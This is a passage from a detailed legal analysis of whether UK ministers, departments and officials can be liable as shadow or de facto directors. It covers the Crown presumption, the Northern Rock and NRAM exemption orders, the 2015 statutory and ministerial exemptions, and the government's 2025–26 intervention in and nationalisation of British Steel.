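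If the instructions came instead from a state holding company, that company could be liable for wrongful trading, because section 214 does not contain the Companies Act's exception for parent companies. The holding company could pay only what it had, so a liquidator who wanted more would need to show that the department was also directing the board.

None of the cases from *Hydrodam* to BHS involved a UK government body as the alleged shadow or de facto director, so they do not establish whether a claim against the department would succeed. The department would probably begin by arguing that the legislation does not bind it.

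### Does the legislation bind the Crown?

English law presumes that an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which here means central government. Lady Hale (2017) restated the rule for a unanimous Supreme Court in *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice*. Mr Black, a prisoner with heart disease, complained that staff and other inmates were smoking where the Health Act 2006 prohibited it. He wanted prisoners to have confidential access to the telephone line for reporting breaches. The government replied that the smoking ban did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state prisons.

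According to Hale, an Act binds the Crown only through express words or necessary implication. The test is whether, given the Act's words, context and purpose, Parliament "must have meant the Crown to be bound". A claimant must show more than that binding the Crown would be better for the public, but need not show that the Act would otherwise be wholly useless. A court may also consider whether the government is likely to achieve the same purpose voluntarily.

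Mr Black had a good argument, because the Act listed prisons among the places that regulations could exempt from the ban, and most prisons belong to the state. He lost because another part of the Act stated expressly that it bound the Crown, and Hale, with "considerable reluctance", treated that contrast as conclusive.

The Insolvency Act also has an express provision. Under section 434, the parts of the Act that derive from the Insolvency Act 1985, along with some later additions, bind the Crown so far as they affect or relate to:

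- remedies against companies or individuals, or against their property;
- the priority of debts;
- transactions at an undervalue, and preferences (payments that unfairly favour one creditor);
- voluntary arrangements with creditors;
- discharge from bankruptcy.

Wrongful trading derives from section 15 of the 1985 Act, which is why section 214 can apply to conduct from 28 April 1986, eight months before it came into force. The liquidator therefore only has to show that the claim falls within the list.

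Only the first item is promising. An order to contribute to a company's assets is a remedy, but a government department is not a company or an individual in the ordinary sense. The other items mostly concern the government as a creditor. For example, it must accept its place in the order of repayment, and it must accept that a bankrupt's discharge releases him from his debts. The first item probably has a similar purpose, to hold the tax authorities to the same limits as other creditors when they pursue an insolvent debtor.

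A liquidator could reply that section 434 begins with "for the avoidance of doubt", so its list may only confirm part of what the Act already meant. That argument is difficult after *Black*. Parliament listed the matters on which the Act binds the Crown, and a court will be reluctant to add another.

He could also sue the minister, who is clearly an individual. The barristers' chambers 6KBW, writing about criminal statutes, describe the Crown as including ministers and Crown servants. If the word has the same meaning in section 434, the first item might cover a remedy against a minister. A court would probably want clearer words before accepting this argument, because it would make the minister personally liable for a decision taken on the government's behalf.

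Necessary implication does not help the liquidator much either. Section 214 works less well if the person who really controlled the company is exempt, but the liquidator can still sue the appointed directors, and the government can compensate creditors voluntarily.

A better argument for the liquidator is that the government has not always relied on the presumption. During the financial crisis it made orders modifying section 214 for Northern Rock and several other banks, and Parliament has since enacted a general exemption for some of what ministers say to boards. The liquidator can argue that ministers would not need protection from a section that could not apply to them, but the protection was probably a precaution. Hale cited an earlier Privy Council case, about water pipes in Bombay, which accepted that express protection for the Crown in one part of an Act need not imply that the rest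 binds it. Ministers' fears in 2008 are also poor evidence of what Parliament meant in 1985.

Section 214 therefore probably does not bind the Crown itself, although the point is open to argument. Disqualification and compensation orders raise much the same question, because section 21 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act applies section 434 to them. The presumption also covers the Companies Act, including the provision that extends the general duties to shadow directors. A liquidator might try to rely instead on the older judge-made duties, since the presumption concerns only statutes, but the general duties have replaced them.

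Nominees and state-owned companies cannot count on the presumption. On the reasoning in *Kuwait Asia Bank*, a nominee does not vote as a government employee. A state-owned company would have to show that it was acting as the Crown's agent or that a statute gave it the Crown's status. A government may have good reasons to set up a holding company that keeps ministers away from a board, but the company could then become the defendant instead of the Crown, and the law probably protects the Crown but not the company.

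## The exemptions for ministers, from Northern Rock to the general rule of 2015

When the government nationalised Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had been relying on state support, it wrote an exemption from the shadow director rules for this one bank rather than leave a court to decide whether the law on wrongful trading bound the Crown. The exemption was in *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008*, which the Treasury made on 21 February 2008, as soon as the Banking (Special Provisions) Act had become law. The next day every share in the bank passed to the Treasury Solicitor, a senior government lawyer, who held them on the Treasury's behalf. In 2015 Parliament created a general exemption, which applies to every company but covers fewer people and fewer kinds of instruction.

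### Article 17 of the Northern Rock order

Under article 17, for as long as the Treasury owned the whole of Northern Rock, none of the following could count as a shadow director of the bank or its group companies under a list of specified provisions:

- a Minister of the Crown;
- the Treasury;
- the Treasury Solicitor;
- the Bank of England;
- anyone who worked for them or acted on their behalf.

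The exemption applied whatever instructions the board received. If the Treasury had ordered the directors to change mortgage rates every week, and they had always obeyed, it would have met the ordinary definition of a shadow director, but the listed provisions would still not have applied to it.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* mentions the exemption in half a sentence, as one for "specified public sector persons", and gives no reason. The reason was probably that the directors were likely to do as the Treasury asked, since it was the bank's only owner, had supported it financially, and could dismiss any director by letter under the same order.

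The exemption would have ended if the Treasury had sold a single share. A buyer might then have wanted to sue over the Treasury's earlier instructions. On the natural reading, the exemption would still have covered those instructions, but the drafting is less clear than it is for the bank's appointed directors, whose protection expressly continued after they left office.

### What the Schedule included and left out

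The Schedule to the order lists the provisions that article 17 disapplied. The most important are the general duties in sections 170 to 177 of the Companies Act 2006 and wrongful trading under section 214 of the Insolvency Act. Others concern loans to directors, large property deals with them, and derivative claims, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The 2006 Act was coming into force in stages, so the Schedule also lists sections of the Companies Act 1985. Much of the rest covers administrative requirements, such as the register of directors.

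The entry for section 249 of the Insolvency Act could have been worth a lot of money, though it looks minor. Section 249 defines who is "connected" with a company, and the definition includes shadow directors. If an insolvent company has unfairly favoured one creditor, a liquidator can usually challenge payments from the previous six months, or from the previous two years if the creditor was connected. The Bank of England had lent heavily to Northern Rock, so it had good reason to avoid being treated as a shadow director for this purpose.

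The Schedule does not mention fraudulent trading under section 213 of the Insolvency Act, but adding it would have changed little. Anyone who knowingly takes part in running a business with intent to defraud its creditors can be liable, whether or not they are a director of any kind, so an exemption from shadow directorship is no defence. The exemption is also no defence to a claim that someone dishonestly helped a director to breach a duty.

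The omission of the Company Directors Disqualification Act is more surprising, because that Act does apply to shadow directors. The drafters may have thought an exemption unnecessary because the Secretary of State was unlikely to ask a court to disqualify the Treasury. Some criminal offences that extend to shadow directors are also missing, such as concealing a company's property before it goes into liquidation. An obvious argument for leaving those offences in force is that ministers can run a bank without hiding its assets.

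### Hiring, removing and protecting the bank's directors

Article 9 let the Treasury remove any director of Northern Rock, or end a director's service contract, by writing to the bank. The law treated the removal or termination as the bank's own act. A dismissed director could still claim compensation from the bank but not from the Treasury.

Under article 10 the Treasury could appoint directors in the same way, whatever the bank's articles of association required, and could set their pay. The financial regulator did not have to approve each new director, provided it was satisfied that at least two suitable people were running the business.

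Under article 11, nobody could sue the directors themselves for anything they did or failed to do as directors while the Treasury owned the bank, unless the Treasury agreed in writing. This covered everyone appointed during that period, and existing directors if the Treasury approved in writing of their staying on. Existing directors remained answerable for what they had done before nationalisation. The order also disapplied section 232 of the Companies Act, which normally voids any promise by a company to excuse its directors from liability.

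Suppose the Treasury had told the board to sell £1 billion of mortgages quickly, and the bank had sold them for £100 million less than they were worth. The bank could not have sued the Treasury as a shadow director, and it would have needed the Treasury's permission to sue the directors who obeyed. As the only shareholder, the Treasury would have borne the loss first. Creditors would have lost money only if the bank could not pay them, and they would then have had nobody obvious to pursue.

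This arrangement made sense for a bank that the state owned outright and was supporting with public money. It would be much harder to defend at a company with private shareholders, who would bear part of the loss and have no say in whether anyone could sue.

### The general rule

Before 2015, the Companies Act exempted only professional advice. Section 90 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 added two further exemptions, which took effect on 26 May that year. They now appear in section 251(2) of the Companies Act, under the heading *Shadow director*. A person is not a shadow director "by reason only" that the directors act:

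- (a) on advice that the person gives in a professional capacity;
- (b) in accordance with "instructions, a direction, guidance or advice" that the person gives in exercising a function conferred by or under an enactment (the statutory exemption);
- (c) in accordance with "guidance or advice" that the person gives as a Minister of the Crown (the ministerial exemption).

Section 90 made the same change to the definitions in the Insolvency Act, which matters for wrongful trading, and in the Company Directors Disqualification Act. Section 91 made the equivalent changes for Northern Ireland.

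| | Northern Rock order, 2008 | General rule, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Northern Rock and its group, while the Treasury owned all of the bank | All companies |
| Who can rely on it | Ministers, the Treasury, the Treasury Solicitor, the Bank of England, and their staff and agents | Anyone exercising a statutory function; ministers, when they give guidance or advice |
| Instructions with no statutory basis | Covered | Not covered |
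| Disqualification | Not covered | Covered |
| Protection for the appointed directors | Yes | No |

The last row covers a nominee who votes as a minister advises without thinking about the company. The ministerial exemption may protect the minister, but the nominee has still breached the duty of independent judgment.

### Why Parliament added the exemptions

The official notes to the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* say that section 90 refines the definition of a shadow director to exclude people who give directions under legislation and ministers acting in their official capacity "when issuing advice or guidance". The drafters therefore seem to have left instructions out of the ministerial exemption deliberately. The notes do not explain what problem the exemption was meant to solve for ministers.

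The exemptions were part of a reform with almost the opposite aim. Witney recounts that at the G8 summit the government hosted in June 2013, leaders promised to act against people who misuse companies. The government's discussion paper the following month covered criminals' use of front directors but made no proposals about shadow directors. By April 2014 the government was considering whether to state clearly that directors' general duties apply to shadow directors. This led to section 89 of the 2015 Act, which was followed by an exemption in section 90 for some of what ministers do.

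Parliament seems to have paid little attention to this change. Hansard (2015), the official record of debates, shows Lord Leigh of Hurley telling a House of Lords committee on 19 January 2015 that the Bill would not change the definition of a shadow director. Shortly afterwards, the committee agreed without debate to the clause that changed it. Courts sometimes use a minister's statements in Parliament to resolve an ambiguity in an Act, but the committee heard no ministerial statement on this clause.

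The committee's discussion of section 89 shows why the limits of the exemptions matter. Baroness Neville-Rolfe said the government expected shadow directors to meet the same standards as appointed ones wherever possible. She acknowledged a difficulty with conflicts of interest. An appointed director with a conflict can ask the other directors to authorise it, but a shadow director may be unable to. Witney points out that the procedure would be odd for a shadow director, because it depends on approval by independent directors, and a shadow director is by definition someone whose instructions the board follows.

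A state has more conflicts than most shadow directors. It may regulate the company, buy its products and fund its competitors at the same time. If its instructions fall outside the exemptions and the duty to avoid conflicts applies in full, the state could breach that duty without treating the company badly. Neville-Rolfe promised to consider using the power in section 89 to adapt shadow directors' duties by regulation. A government could use this power in its own favour, but the regulations would not affect liability for wrongful trading.

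### Instructions with no statutory basis

Suppose the government owns 60 per cent of a vaccine manufacturer, and no Act gives ministers any special power over it. The health secretary writes to the board: "You may want to keep the Leeds laboratory, as we are likely to need it in the next pandemic." This is advice, so the ministerial exemption covers it, even if the board has followed every such letter for three years. If she writes "Keep the Leeds laboratory open", she has given an instruction, and neither exemption applies. If the board habitually obeys such instructions, the state could become a shadow director.

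Many real letters would fall between the two. "The Secretary of State expects the board to keep the Leeds laboratory" sounds like an instruction, but it does not quite order anything. *Deverell* makes the distinction harder to draw, because the Court of Appeal held that advice can amount to a direction. The court did not need to separate advice from direction, since either could make someone a shadow director.

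The government has a good argument that the ministerial exemption must be fairly wide. Advice that a board ignores, or follows only occasionally, never made anyone a shadow director, so the exemption is useful only if it covers advice that a board habitually follows. Under *Deverell*, giving that kind of advice could make someone a shadow director. A claimant would answer that Parliament listed instructions and directions in the exemption for statutory functions but omitted them from the ministerial one, so a minister cannot bring an order within the ministerial exemption by calling it advice.

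Both arguments are sound, and no reported decision seems to reconcile them. A court would probably ask whether the minister had really left the decision to the board. It could look at what happened when the directors last refused, or at whether the letter asked them to confirm that they had complied. A minister who can dismiss the whole board would find it harder to present a firm request as a suggestion.

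The letters in *Keating* show how close a case could be. They pressed the Irish port company not to pay bonuses, but did not amount to directives. If a UK minister sent similar letters, the government would call them guidance on pay policy. A claimant would reply that the minister expected the board to obey them, which is not usually true of guidance.

The government might rely on the exemption for statutory functions instead of arguing about the word "advice". Ministers often invest public money under an Act. If the Act allows a minister to lend to industry on whatever conditions he chooses, the statutory exemption probably covers the conditions in the loan agreement. It is much less likely to cover an instruction by telephone a year later about which supplier to use. The government could argue that a power to invest includes a power to look after the investment, but that would protect almost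 any instruction to a company that had received public money. Parliament would then have had little reason to limit the ministerial exemption to guidance and advice.

Owning a company's shares is not enough to bring a government within the statutory exemption. A government that uses a special resolution to order a board to act is using a power that any sole owner has under the company's constitution, and a court is unlikely to treat this as exercising a statutory function. The exemption would therefore probably not stop a liquidator from relying on a series of such orders.

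The National Wealth Fund is in a different position because the Treasury issues the fund's strategic steer under an Act. The statutory exemption should cover the steer even if it is worded as an order. The exemption would not cover a Treasury official who told the fund which wind farm to finance, unless the Act also gave the Treasury that power.

A minister might also use a statutory power incorrectly, for example by giving a direction without first consulting the company as the Act requires. The company could argue that an unlawful direction is not an exercise of the function. The government would reply that the exemption would be of little use if it did not apply whenever a court found a procedural mistake. The government's reading seems fairer where the minister honestly tried to use the power, but it is a weak basis for exempting a direction on a subject that the Act does not mention.

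### "By reason only"

The words "by reason only" are hard to apply when a minister has communicated with a board in several ways. For example, a bus manufacturer's directors might follow 20 communications from the transport secretary over three years: 12 directions under an Act, five letters of advice, and three telephone instructions with no statutory basis.

On one reading, the court ignores the 17 exempt communications and asks whether the three telephone calls establish a habit. They might if each concerned a major financial decision, but three could easily be too few. On the other reading, the directors have not acted "only" on exempt communications, so the exemption does not apply and the claimant can rely on all 20. Three careless calls would then expose the minister to a claim based on years of proper directions.

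The claimant's reading fits the words slightly better, but the result is hard to justify. A board that obeys a binding direction is obeying the law, which is poor evidence that it usually does what the minister wants. The same phrase appears in section 251(3), the exemption for parent companies. The reason excluded there, that a subsidiary's directors are accustomed to act on the parent's instructions, is the entire definition of a shadow director. "Only" can therefore add little to that subsection, which suggests that the drafters used the phrase as standard wording and not as a hidden limit on the exemption.

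A court would therefore probably count only the telephone calls when deciding whether the directors habitually followed the minister's instructions, but the exempt communications could still be useful evidence. If a letter of advice warned the directors that the minister would replace anyone who caused difficulties, it would help explain why they obeyed the next call.

### De facto directors

Section 90 changed only the definitions of a shadow director, not section 250 of the Companies Act, which covers de facto directors.

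Suppose the transport department sends an official to help the bus manufacturer through a crisis. He attends every board meeting, negotiates the company's loans and decides with the directors which bills to pay. If he is a de facto director, neither exemption helps him, even if everything he said to the board was advice, because the claim is about what he did. His best defence, which worked for Mr Naggar, is that he was acting in another capacity, such as representing a shareholder.

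The Northern Rock order had the same gap. Article 17 dealt with shadow directors, while article 11 protected directors who had been appointed. A Treasury official who took decisions as a board member without being appointed would have had difficulty relying on either. The Treasury could have avoided this by first appointing the official, which required only a letter under article 10.

### Officials and UK Government Investments

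The Northern Rock order expressly covered staff and agents. The ministerial exemption covers only guidance or advice that a person gives "in that person's capacity as a Minister of the Crown", and a civil servant is not a Minister.

An official who writes on a minister's behalf should face little risk. English public law generally treats the acts of officials as the acts of their minister, because no minister could personally do everything that a department does. A letter that begins "the Secretary of State advises" is therefore the minister's advice. But if an official gives a company his own opinion without the minister's knowledge, and the board follows it because of where he works, a claimant could argue that no minister gave any advice. The Treasury is in a stronger position than other departments because the statutory definition of a minister includes the Treasury itself. A Treasury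 official only has to show that he was writing for the Treasury, not for a particular minister.

UKGI is a company, so it is not a minister either, and it generally has no statutory power to direct the companies it looks after. When it passes on the government's views, it can argue that it is only the minister's messenger. That argument is weaker when UKGI forms its own view of a company's strategy and presses the board to adopt it. It might then claim to be giving professional advice, but its client is the government, and courts may doubt that an owner's representative advises a company as the company's own solicitor does.

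The Treasury apparently did not want to rely on arguments like these. On 3 February 2016, just over eight months after the general rule took effect, it made the *NRAM plc (formerly Northern Rock plc) Consequential and Supplementary Provisions Order 2016*. The order dealt with a new state-owned company that was taking over part of the old bank's business, and it included another specific exemption. This exemption protected the same people as in 2008 and added UK Financial Investments Limited, which then managed the government's shares in rescued banks.

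A footnote to the order refers to section 90, so its drafters knew about the general rule. Much of the text is nearly identical to the 2008 wording, including the omission of disqualification, and the drafters may have copied it simply because it was available. But the new order covered things that the general rule does not, most importantly instructions with no statutory basis. It also dealt with a separate definition of "director" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which includes people whose instructions a board habitually follows. Section 90 did not change that definition, so a government that owns a financial company still has a reason to want its own order.

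### Devolved ministers, councils and foreign states

Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland do not hold office in the UK government, so they are not Ministers of the Crown for this purpose. They can use the statutory exemption, because "enactment" includes devolved legislation. Section 90 added Welsh legislation to the definition to make sure of this. But if a Scottish minister advises a publicly owned shipyard to bid for a ferry contract, and no legislation gives her a function to exercise in doing so, she is not exempt. A UK minister who gave the same advice would be exempt. The difference has no obvious justification, and the drafters may not have considered it, since the Northern Ireland version also refers only to Ministers of the Crown.

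English councils might be well protected, even though a council leader is not a minister. A council has only the powers that legislation gives it, including a general power under the Localism Act 2011 to do anything that an individual can do. If a council instructs its housing company to build 200 flats, it can argue that it was exercising a function conferred by an enactment, because all its functions are conferred that way. On that argument, a council could give a company it owns any lawful instruction without becoming a shadow director, while a Secretary of State who relied on the Crown's ordinary powers as an owner could not. A court may be reluctant to accept this. It could hold that a "function" means a particular public task and not a general freedom to do business, but the Act does not define the word that way.

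Foreign governments have the least protection. The ministerial exemption is for UK ministers, and the statutory exemption probably requires UK legislation, so a French minister could not rely on a French statute that let him direct state-owned companies and their subsidiaries. Foreign states are immune from many claims in UK courts, but under section 8 of the State Immunity Act 1978 a state that is a member of a UK company alongside private shareholders is not immune from claims between itself and the company about its membership. It is arguable whether a claim over instructions to the board is about membership.

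### Whether a minister counts as a parent company

The exemption for parent companies in section 251(3) is available only to a "body corporate". It covers the general duties, the rules on transactions that need shareholders' approval, and the rules on contracts with a sole shareholder who is also a director. A department that owns a company is in much the same position as a parent, so it might expect to benefit.

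The parent exemption, which applies only to a "body corporate", probably does not cover the government as a shareholder. Section 1173 of the Companies Act excludes a "corporation sole" from the meaning of that term. A corporation sole is an office that the law treats as a legal person, so that its property passes automatically from one holder to the next. Legislation has given this status to many Secretaries of State and to the Treasury Solicitor, who held the Northern Rock shares. The exemption is therefore not available to them, even when they own all of a company. The Treasury does not fit the definition either, because it is not incorporated, which is partly why it holds shares through the Treasury Solicitor.

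The exclusion may well be an accident. Section 1173 defines "body corporate" for all of the Companies Acts, and nothing in it suggests that the drafters had in mind ministers who give orders to boards. But the words are clear, and a court could not easily read the term to include the one type of corporation that the Act expressly excludes.

A state can use the parent exemption, except for wrongful trading, by putting its shares into a holding company, which is a body corporate. An English council is itself a body corporate, so it can use the exemption directly. So can a foreign state-owned company, because the definition includes bodies incorporated abroad. A French energy company owned by the French state could therefore instruct its British subsidiary every week without taking on the general duties, but a British Secretary of State who instructed a company she owned in the same way would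 have to argue that the Act did not bind the Crown.

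## Directions under statute, British Steel in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the UK government took operational control of British Steel without owning any shares in it. The company belonged to the Chinese group Jingye and had the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire. Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. In March it turned down £500 million of public money to help convert the site to electric furnaces, and announced plans to close the blast furnaces, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). Officials then learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. A blast furnace is expensive and difficult to restart once it cools, and the Department for Business and Trade had no legal power to keep these two running.

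Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and created the power that day, in the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025. A minister told the House of Lords that the legislation was "not about nationalisation", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 contributions to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*. The government therefore controlled British Steel without owning it, and its legal position depended on the terms of the Act.

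### The powers in the 2025 Act

Under section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the Business Secretary can give a steelmaker a notice about particular assets in England if they have gone out of use or may do so, and if he considers it in the public interest for their use to continue or resume. The Act's official notes list the public interest as if it were a separate ground, but the Act requires both conditions.

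He can then give written directions. They can require the company, for example, to:

- enter into contracts, including contracts of employment;
- appoint officers;
- exercise a management function in a particular way;
- make payments to particular people;
- give him information;
- refrain from insolvency proceedings.

The bar on insolvency proceedings applies to the company and the people who run it, but not to its creditors, so an unpaid supplier could still ask a court to wind the company up.

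The company and its "relevant persons" must comply with the minister's directions. Relevant persons include directors, managers and anyone who is a shadow director under the Companies Act definition. The drafters presumably included shadow directors with the owner, Jingye, in mind. If British Steel's directors habitually did what Jingye told them, Jingye also had to obey the minister. The Companies Act's exception for parent companies would not have helped Jingye, because it does not extend to the steel Act.

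If somebody disobeys a direction, or the minister thinks they might, section 3 lets him do anything that the company or its relevant persons could do to keep the assets in safe use. He can enter the site by force, sign contracts, appoint officers, lend money and exercise "any function of management". The Act treats his actions as the company's unless he specifies otherwise in writing. The Crown can recover its expenses from the company or from other companies in the same group.

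Under section 4, anyone who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. Under section 6, nobody can be sued for anything they did, or did not do, in compliance with a direction.

### Seventeen instructions and £377 million

The Business Secretary issued his first instructions on the day the Act passed, to help keep the furnaces in use. Officials and advisers from the accountancy firm EY arrived at Scunthorpe on 12 April, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and to the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel appointed an interim chief executive and an interim chief commercial officer. On 22 April it announced that it would keep both furnaces running and withdraw its redundancy consultation. On 25 April the site was one day away from reaching its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. By 31 January 2026 the government had issued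 17 instructions under the Act, according to the National Audit Office.

The government had spent £377 million by the end of January. British Steel received £359 million of this, mainly for raw materials, wages and energy, and advisers received £15 million. The National Audit Office's *Government spends £377 million in 9 months to keep British Steel's Scunthorpe* puts the running cost at about £1.3 million a day. The department had no budget for the intervention, so the Treasury approved each transfer separately. Auditors expected the total to exceed £642 million by June 2026.

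The government classifies its loan to British Steel as a debt to the Crown under the Act, although the auditors saw no sign that the company could repay it. Only section 3, which lets the minister act in the company's place, mentions such a debt. This suggests that he was using that power as well as directions, at least to fund the company.

### Whether the directions made the minister a shadow director

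The minister did not become a shadow director by giving written directions under section 2, because the 2015 exemption for statutory functions covers exactly this kind of direction. The exemption matters because a board that follows 17 instructions in less than ten months may well be accustomed to act on them.

The steel Act itself supports the conclusion that the minister's directions do not make him a shadow director. If they did, he would also be a "relevant person" and would have to obey his own directions or risk prison, which Parliament cannot have intended.

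The exemption extends only as far as the power does, and directions under section 2 must be in writing. Officials were on site throughout, and if one of them had orally told a manager to put off repairing a roof, that would not have been a direction under section 2. The government might rely on section 3 instead, which lets the minister take whatever steps he considers appropriate and require anyone on the premises to help, without putting anything in writing. But section 3 applies only if someone disobeys the directions, or if there is a risk that someone will disobey or frustrate them. The government could easily have shown such a risk in April 2025, when the owner wanted to close the furnaces. It would have been harder to show a year later, with new executives in charge and Jingye's people shut out.

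A direction must also be for the purpose of securing the continued and safe use of the assets in the notice. Network Rail, the state-owned railway operator, gets 80 per cent of its steel from British Steel. An order for British Steel to sell it rails at half price would help another public body, but would not obviously help keep a furnace running. British Steel could challenge that order in court, and the exemption might not cover it.

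*Anything but Ironclad*, by Tasneem Ghazi, a doctoral student in law at University College London, describes the powers as virtually unrestrained despite these limits. It notes that two parliamentary committees have called such directions "disguised legislative instruments". They have legal force, and disobeying them is a crime, but Parliament does not have to approve them. Ghazi's complaint about scrutiny is fair. The Act does not require the minister to publish his directions or show them to Parliament, and it has no expiry date. Ministers only promised to report every four sitting weeks. But the restriction on purpose is a real limit, because a court could enforce it.

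A written direction is still much better for the company than a telephone call to a nominee. The directors know that the minister made the decision, what it was and which power he used, and they can prove this later, although the public may know much less.

### Acting in the company's place

The 2015 exemption does not help a minister who acts as a de facto director, and section 3 lets him do the things a director does, such as choosing executives or committing the company to a large iron ore contract. The former Conservative minister John Redwood (2025) objected in *In the absence of a clear plan to improve an industry nationalisation* that the Business Secretary would be acting for a company "of which he is not a director". But the Business Secretary could be a de facto director without being appointed.

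A claimant would emphasise what the minister and his officials actually did. If they took most of the important decisions for a year, those decisions together would look much like the work of a board. The claimant could add that Parliament considered shadow directors in 2015 and 2025 and did not exempt ministers from the rules on de facto directors either time.

The Act treats the minister's acts as the company's own, but this gives the government only a weak argument that no director did anything. A contract that a director signs for a company is also the company's contract, and the company can still sue the director if signing it was a breach of duty. Section 3(3) gives the iron ore supplier a contract with British Steel without settling what the person who signed it owes the company. Read literally, the subsection would also mean the company lent money to itself whenever the minister made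 a loan under section 3, so he presumably has to specify otherwise in writing.

The government has a better argument in the capacity in which the minister acted, as Mr Holland did. The minister was using a power that Parliament had given to the Secretary of State. A director must promote the success of the company, while section 3 allows the minister to act only to keep certain assets in use. Those aims could easily conflict at a company losing £700,000 a day, because keeping the furnaces alight might have served the Act's purpose but harmed British Steel. If the minister had also owed the duty in section 172 of the Companies Act, he could have breached it by using his power properly.

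An administrator, the insolvency practitioner who takes over a failing company, manages the company and makes contracts that bind it, but he acts under insolvency legislation and does not become a director by doing so. A court would probably treat a minister who stayed within section 3 the same way, though no reported case appears to have tested the point. The Companies Act may not bind the Crown in any event.

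A minister who went beyond section 3 could not rely on this argument. British Steel also has sites on Teesside and at Skinningrove. If the notice covered only the Scunthorpe furnaces and an official closed the Teesside mill to save money, the government would have to show that the saving was needed to keep the furnaces running. Otherwise the official would have been managing part of the company without statutory power.

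### The directors who obeyed

Without section 6, directors might need to put the company into administration to avoid liability for wrongful trading, even though the minister could direct them to stay out of insolvency proceedings and have them prosecuted if they disobeyed.

Section 6 removes the conflict by providing that anything done "or not done, in compliance with" a direction creates no cause of action against the person who complied. It does not mention wrongful trading, but a court would very probably apply it to such a claim, because otherwise a director could go to prison for starting insolvency proceedings or have to compensate creditors for not starting them.

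The protection is narrower than what Northern Rock's directors had, because it covers British Steel's directors only when they comply with a direction. Suppose a direction required them to buy 100,000 tonnes of pellets but set no price, and they carelessly paid twice the market rate. The company could argue that the direction did not require them to overpay.

Section 6 does not protect the minister either, because he gives directions rather than complying with them. He has to rely on the exemption for statutory functions and on the Crown's general position. The minister may compensate a company that loses money by obeying, and may set up a scheme for compensation, but the Act does not require him to do either.

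### The transfer of July 2026

On 14 May 2026, the government told Parliament that it had tried to negotiate a sale with Jingye but could not agree terms (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It introduced a nationalisation Bill the same day. The Act became law on 15 July and allows the Business Secretary to make regulations transferring either a steelmaker's shares and other securities or its "property, rights and liabilities" (UK Parliament, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, 2026, long title).

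He used it at once, in transfer regulations dated 15 July that took effect on 16 July, before Parliament had seen them. Blair McDougall, a junior business minister, apologised to MPs for this and cited commercial and diplomatic sensitivities, according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026). He said that an independent valuer would decide Jingye's compensation and that it "could be nil". A House of Lords committee later drew the House's special attention to the regulations because of their political or legal importance. The regulations remained law after the period for objections ended on 26 October, according to the UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* (2026).

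The title of those regulations suggests that the state took over British Steel's business rather than the shares in the company that owned it. This could matter for any claim about decisions taken in 2025. After a share transfer, the company remains the same legal person and keeps its claims, but the state would own it and is unlikely to want to sue itself. After a property transfer, a claim stays with the old company unless the regulations move it too. If Jingye still owned the old company, it would have a much stronger reason than the state to pursue the claim.

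The government also made a second set of regulations, the *Modification of the Law (British Steel Limited Property Transfer) Regulations 2026* (2026). Its title suggests a power like the one headed "Power to change law" in the *Banking Act 2009* (2009), and the nationalisation Bill drew heavily on that Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). Ministers could use such a power to repeat the protections in the Northern Rock order. Unless the 2026 Act or its regulations contain similar wording, ministers have only the general exemptions of 2015, and the new board has no special protection for decisions it takes after the transfer.

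### Two officials on a board of nine

British Steel has since announced a board of nine, with a chair to be appointed later. Four are non-executive directors from industry and three are the company's own executives. The other two are "shareholder representatives": Eoin Parker, an official at the Department for Business and Trade, and Lorna Gratton, a director at UKGI.

Parker is responsible for the government's sponsorship of the steel sector, so he is very close to the kind of policy official UKGI advises against putting on a board. The sector includes Tata Steel, which is receiving £500 million from the government to convert its Port Talbot works. If British Steel's board discussed how to win a customer from Tata, Parker would have a conflict of interest that he should at least disclose. He previously ran the department's work on company law, so he should recognise the problem.

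The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists Gratton in June 2026 as UKGI's Director for Site Management, so she was involved in the government's intervention before she joined the board. Like the directors who sat on both boards in the Pioneer case, she and Parker may be asked to consider matters for British Steel on which they have already helped form the government's view, and they need to consider each one afresh.

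Two votes out of nine are well short of a majority, but the government owns the business and said it would appoint the board. The risk is that the other seven directors also get used to doing what ministers want. McDougall told MPs the company would discuss how to support the government's wider steel strategy, including by supplying specialist grades that British manufacturers cannot buy at home.

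The Business Secretary would need a statutory power to be exempt if he ordered, rather than advised, the board to make one of these grades at a loss. The 2025 Act would provide that power only if the new grade was necessary to keep the specified assets in use.

Even that limited power may not last. In February 2026 the Department for Business and Trade said in *British Steel* (2026) that ministers would end the directions once they found a solution for the site. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026), the nationalisation Bill included a repeal of the 2025 Act. Unless the new legislation includes another power of direction, the government will have less protection when it gives orders to British Steel as its owner than it had when Jingye owned the company.

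## Keeping a distance, the Post Office

Ministers gave orders to British Steel without owning it, but they mostly left the Post Office's board alone even though they owned the whole company. They did so even while the company was prosecuting sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, on evidence from its faulty Horizon accounting system. The public inquiry has published much of the advice that ministers received, so readers can check whether ministers held back because they feared becoming shadow directors.

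Concern about shadow directorship seems to have played only a small part in the government's decision to keep its distance from the Post Office. Officials clearly warned ministers about shadow directorship in June 2019, and the minister who received the warning remembers other warnings. But the prosecutions had stopped in 2015, and officials mostly gave policy reasons for keeping a distance.

### The warning of June 2019

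In March 2019 the High Court ruled against the Post Office in the first stage of a claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. Greg Clark, who ran the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), wanted the company to compensate them without delay. The Post Office instead tried to have the judge removed, and then to appeal. On 4 June Clark asked his officials how he could get the company to change course.

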